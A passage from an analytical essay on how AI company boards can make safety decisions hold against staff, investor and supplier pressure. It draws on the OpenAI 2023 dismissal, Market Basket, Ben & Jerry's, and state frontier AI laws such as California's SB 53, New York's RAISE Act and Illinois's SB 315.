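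These changes came together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Support for Demoulas may also have faded before the board acted. In January 2025 a recently retired executive told two directors that he doubted a boycott or walkout would happen. InsideLowell (2025), a local news site, described the workforce as younger and less sentimental than in 2014, though it quoted an employee who was torn. Demoulas denies having planned a stoppage, and one director admitted he had not verified the early reports. The judge had to decide whether the directors acted in good faith, not whether a walkout would have succeeded. If few people were ready to walk out, the board's precautions deserve less credit.

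The removal also led to death threats against the directors and the sisters. Two weeks after the suspension, two headquarters employees who supported Demoulas described their workplace as confusing and stressful (Chesto, 2025, *What’s happening inside Market Basket?*). Still, Laster found that the company performed well after Demoulas left.

In the removal test, *s* was close to zero for several weeks in 2014 and apparently close to one in 2025, under the same chief executive. So a board should not assume that a chief executive's popularity or talent fixes the loss it can expect. The comparison is limited for AI companies, though, because the 2025 directors had the majority owners behind them and faced no competitor ready to hire the whole warehouse staff. OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to support them, and Microsoft was ready to hire their employees.

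### Cases that nobody hears about

These disputes became famous because something dramatic happened. When a board replaces its chief executive without a protest, the press runs a short item, or none if the company is private. This makes exit threats look more successful than they are. Suppose boards remove 100 chief executives and have to reverse ten of those decisions. If the press covers all ten reversals but only nine of the other 90 removals, readers will hear of 19 removals and conclude that more than half failed, when only 10% did.

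There is also a bias in the other direction, because some boards never attempt a removal they expect to lose, and these cases leave even less trace. If the membership of OpenAI's board had not changed, Sutskever might have kept waiting, and outsiders would have seen a stable company with a contented board. Exit threats may therefore have their greatest effect on decisions that directors never put to a vote.

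The AI cases are also few and closely connected. Microsoft appears in several of them, and Altman, Murati and Hoffman each took part in more than one. All the disputes happened while AI researchers were scarce and investors had a lot of money to spend. Only one of the seven tested whether a board could dismiss a popular chief executive against the wishes of the staff. The others help explain what happened at OpenAI, but they cannot show how often it would happen again.

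Hindsight also makes it easy to call whatever a company lost in a crisis its critical resource. In a fair test, researchers would name the resource in advance, along with who could withdraw it and where they could go, and then record whether the board's decision held. They could do this for every change of chief executive, including the uneventful ones, at AI companies above a certain size. They would still miss the removals that boards considered and abandoned, unless directors were willing to talk about them.

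## What could make a board's safety decision hold

A board can prepare before it makes a decision that staff, investors or suppliers will resist. No AI company has publicly tested such preparations in a serious dispute, so the case for most of them is based on what went wrong at companies that lacked them.

### Giving staff less reason to leave

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for the way public companies lose their social commitments under market pressure. A bidder may offer a high price for a responsible company because it expects to earn more by running it irresponsibly. Each shareholder has too few votes to affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan may sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore raise profits themselves before a bidder appears.

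*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their shareholders but gave equity to employees and cloud companies, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These superstakeholders want profit as much as other shareholders do, and they also control something the company needs. Shares give employees more reason to favor a gamble, because they receive part of the gain if it succeeds. An employee who receives only a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, because she would gain little from a successful gamble and could lose her job if it failed.

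The chapter suggests paying staff in shares whose number depends on safety. For example, an engineer might receive 1,200 shares if the company went three years without a serious accident, and 800 if it didn't. But if taking more risk raised the share price by over 50%, she would make more money with 800 shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so the penalty would have to be much larger to matter at a company growing that fast. Someone must also decide what counts as an accident, and some harms may appear only after the shares have vested.

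A simpler measure would be to protect employees' chance to sell their shares if the board dismisses the chief executive. A company could agree with several buyers on dates for tender offers that go ahead whoever is chief executive. Buyers would probably want a lower price for giving up the right to withdraw, and no contract can stop the shares from losing value. But employees would have one less reason to sign a letter opposing the dismissal in the first few days.

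OpenAI's directors lost the support of Murati, their interim chief executive, within two days. A board could prepare for this by keeping an emergency succession plan and making sure that the candidates already work closely with the research leaders. Every company needs such a plan in case its chief executive falls ill, so having one doesn't signal a dismissal. But asking a candidate whether she would stay after a contested dismissal would suggest that the board is considering one, and she might warn the chief executive, so the board may learn her answer too late.

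The board also needs reasons it can publish on the day it acts. An outside lawyer could check the main accusations beforehand and prepare a version that doesn't identify informants. This takes time, increases the risk of a leak and could lead to a defamation claim. Evidence won't persuade everyone, as Murati and Sutskever showed when they changed sides. It would help most with undecided employees, and a cascade of signatures can stall if even one or two of them wait. Under the removal test, good preparation helps the company keep a larger share of its capacity.

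### Money without conditions

A cash reserve gives a board time before the company needs new investors. OpenAI reportedly expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, so six months without new investment would have required about $22.5 billion. The directors would have to control the reserve, because otherwise executives might spend it on data centres before the board needs it. Holding that much cash is expensive while competitors are buying chips, and it only delays the need for another funding round.

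The conditions attached to an investment matter more than whether the investor has a vote. Investors without votes can't replace directors, but they can still have influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. A board could require its independent directors to vote separately on any funding term that depends on the company's legal structure or on who runs it. At OpenAI, this rule would have forced a discussion of such terms in October 2024, before the company accepted $6.6 billion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a warning by the legal scholar Gad Weiss that venture capitalists who pay in stages can use each stage to make safety a lower priority. A board might therefore do better with a smaller sum paid all at once.

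Investors can respond by choosing another company. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) predicts that a company that strictly rules out the pursuit of profit will raise less capital than competitors that leave the matter vague. A company that is alone in refusing investors' conditions will find it harder to raise money, and could fall behind competitors that accept them.

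The Harvard chapter also mentions two kinds of debt that reward a company for keeping its mission. The company doesn't have to repay a *corporate social responsibility bond* if it meets its social goals. *Flexible low yield paper* is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes the other shareholders. With either, a company could pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of equity. But the debt would have to be very large. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a decision that broke the mission but raised the company's value by 1% would be worth about $8.5 billion to shareholders, so they would still gain from it unless the bond was larger than that. According to the chapter, such debt would probably attract too few investors.

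### Suppliers that might hire the staff

Using several cloud companies, as Anthropic does, makes it less likely that one of them can stop a developer's work. A developer could also ask each supplier to guarantee service in its contract for a year after any change of directors or chief executive. The contract could also let the developer postpone minimum purchases during a safety pause. Suppliers would probably charge more for these terms or demand a longer commitment.

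These terms wouldn't have protected OpenAI's board against Microsoft's offer to hire the company's employees. According to Gatti's summary, Tallarita argues that constraints on a company achieve little if competitors can hire its people and use their knowledge without those constraints.

A contract could bar a compute partner from hiring more than, say, 5% of the developer's technical staff in the six months after a change of chief executive. Other rich companies could still make offers. An agreement between companies not to hire staff can also break competition law, and a California court might refuse to enforce it. The clause would also hurt employees who want more caution, since OpenAI's staff had some success in influencing management partly because they could move to Anthropic.

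A licence term would interfere less with people's careers. If the partner hired more than an agreed number of the developer's employees, it would lose the right to use the developer's unreleased technology for a year. Employees could still leave, but they could not immediately continue the same work at the partner. The partner would demand a lot in return for agreeing to this term, and the developer would have to negotiate it while relations were still good.

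### Evidence that executives don't control

Part-time directors who rely on management for information need an independent ally inside the company, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board*. This could be an internal audit team, or an ethics board that commissions outside tests, hears from whistleblowers and reports to the directors.

A company can easily bypass an ethics board that only gives advice. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of such a board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check risks less thoroughly if they expect the ethics board to catch their mistakes.

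AI companies have promised few checks of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and most described no executive with special responsibility for risk. It was often unclear who could veto a decision. These scores measure written promises, so a company may do better or worse in practice. But a company that matched the best governance promise among its peers on every criterion would score 75%, which suggests that most could improve by adopting promises other companies have already made.

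A board could also employ a few engineers with the right to see all test results and run further tests. Their salaries would be small compared with the cost of training a model. To stay independent, they shouldn't own company shares or depend on executives for promotion. They would still need colleagues to explain how the models work, and those colleagues might tell them less after an unwelcome report. Outside evaluators are less exposed to this pressure, but they often know less about the company and may hope that it will hire them again.

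AI may also make chief executives less dependent on their directors' advice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can get private advice from an AI system and so has less reason to share information with directors. Companies in the model respond by making boards less independent, which restores some of the information sharing but makes the chief executive harder to dismiss. Directors who use AI themselves reduce the problem but don't solve it. This result is theoretical, but the executives of AI companies can probably use the best systems before anyone else.

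### Delaying a release instead of dismissing someone

A smaller decision gives employees and investors less reason to fight it. If a board delays a model by three months, employees keep their chief executive and probably most of the value of their shares, and investors lose some revenue. Few people would resign over that. The board can also end a delay when new test results come in, whereas OpenAI's directors could not return to their earlier position after dismissing Altman.

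Whether a board's safety decision holds depends partly on what happens if the board does nothing. When a committee can only object, an AI model is released whenever the committee knows too little to object. If each major release needed the committee's signature, executives would have to bring evidence to get it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate sometimes does better by withholding information, but executives who needed a signature would gain nothing by staying silent. They could still choose which evidence to present, and a committee that had to approve every small update would soon sign without reading.

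A delay can't solve every problem. A board that distrusts its chief executive would still have to judge the delayed model on evidence from that person. The company could also keep using the model internally and train the next one. If delays became frequent, staff and investors would probably react much as they would to the chief executive's dismissal, though more slowly.

### Whether companies can govern themselves

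Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate them. They stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they saw his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

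Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for the new board four days later. They cited the outside review's finding that concerns about the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. But they agreed that AI needs effective regulation, Kachwala reports.

The two sides disagreed mostly about Altman. Taylor and Summers had recent experience with him, but they were describing how he treated directors who supported him. That is weak evidence of what he, the staff or Microsoft would do if the board tried to stop a product he wanted, so their reply barely addressed the argument about profit. Toner and McCauley had a reason to blame the system for a failure that was partly their own. And one failed dismissal doesn't prove that a better-prepared board would fail.

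Tallarita reaches a conclusion similar to Toner and McCauley's without relying on anyone's opinion of Altman. Contracts can't cover every situation, so company law gives somebody the right to decide when something unforeseen happens. This works for a factory, whose owner can shut it down, but may not for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. He therefore wants governments to use "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation. In the meantime, he thinks AI companies should choose directors with more varied views and expect them to spend more time on the job.

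Gatti adds that a company could write its social duties into much more specific contracts, but the lawyers who draft them work for managers and investors. Someone would have to represent the public in the negotiations, as the attorneys general did when OpenAI restructured.

### What state law adds

Attorneys general have no charity to protect at a company that began as an ordinary business. But three states have passed laws that apply more widely, covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and placing the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

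| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

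The whistleblower rules could help directors most. In California, large developers must let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously, send those employees monthly updates, and give directors a quarterly summary of reports. Directors and officers accused in a report do not receive the summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Illinois's requirements seem much the same, though Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as an advance on California's.

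California's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. When a catastrophic risk breaks no law, only employees whose work involves serious safety incidents are protected for reporting it. The risk must also be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower rules, but LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's.

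Lawyers disagree about the penalty for retaliation in California. Greenberg Traurig puts it at up to $1 million, while LawAI says that limit applies to other violations and the penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000. The employee can also sue for damages. Officials must understand a report before they can act on it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert.

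Illinois's audits will give directors evidence that executives didn't write. The governor signed the law on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so the first audits are still more than a year away. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. A company that has promised very little will find this easy. Stelling and colleagues found many promises too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

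The fines are also tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic took in about $3 million in revenue every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws may help a board more by giving it a reason for delay that investors must take seriously. A director who wants to delay a model can say that releasing it would violate the company's published framework and therefore state law. But the laws don't stop employees from resigning over the delay. LawAI finds that California's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make the companies change course.

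### A board that nobody can correct

Any protection that helps a board's safety decision hold will protect a careless decision as well as a careful one. Most critics worry that directors with a public mission will do too little because they need investors and staff. Fried and Reiter argue that these directors may also do too much, because investors can't replace them and nobody can reward them for pursuing the mission well.

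The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about 20 years the two sides settled their conflicts privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, prompted several American states to sell their Unilever securities, and cost investors billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

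Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the dismissal nearly destroyed the company and some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They recommend a "kill switch" like the stockholder override they attribute to Anthropic's trust. They accept that this switch makes directors more likely to do too little. It would also restrain directors most when a safety decision was expensive, which is when directors are most needed.

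Two companies are a small sample, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Both boards were also vulnerable to pressure. Their directors had the formal authority to start a dispute but not enough real power to win it, so these cases don't show what a well-protected board would do.

The objection is still serious because, with a ready successor, a cash reserve and limits on hiring, OpenAI's directors might have won in 2023 on accusations they had barely checked, without hearing Altman's side. If he had not misled them, employees would have had no quick way to correct the mistake.

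A company could make its board's powers easy to use for a short time and harder to use for longer. Directors might be able to delay a release for 90 days on their own, but need outside evaluators to agree to any extension. Before dismissing the chief executive, they would have to hear the chief executive's answer to the accusations, unless waiting was dangerous. Directors would serve fixed terms, so none could stay indefinitely. Executives might wait out the 90 days, and the evaluators could also be wrong. But the evaluators would own no shares in the company and would not be defending a decision they had already made.
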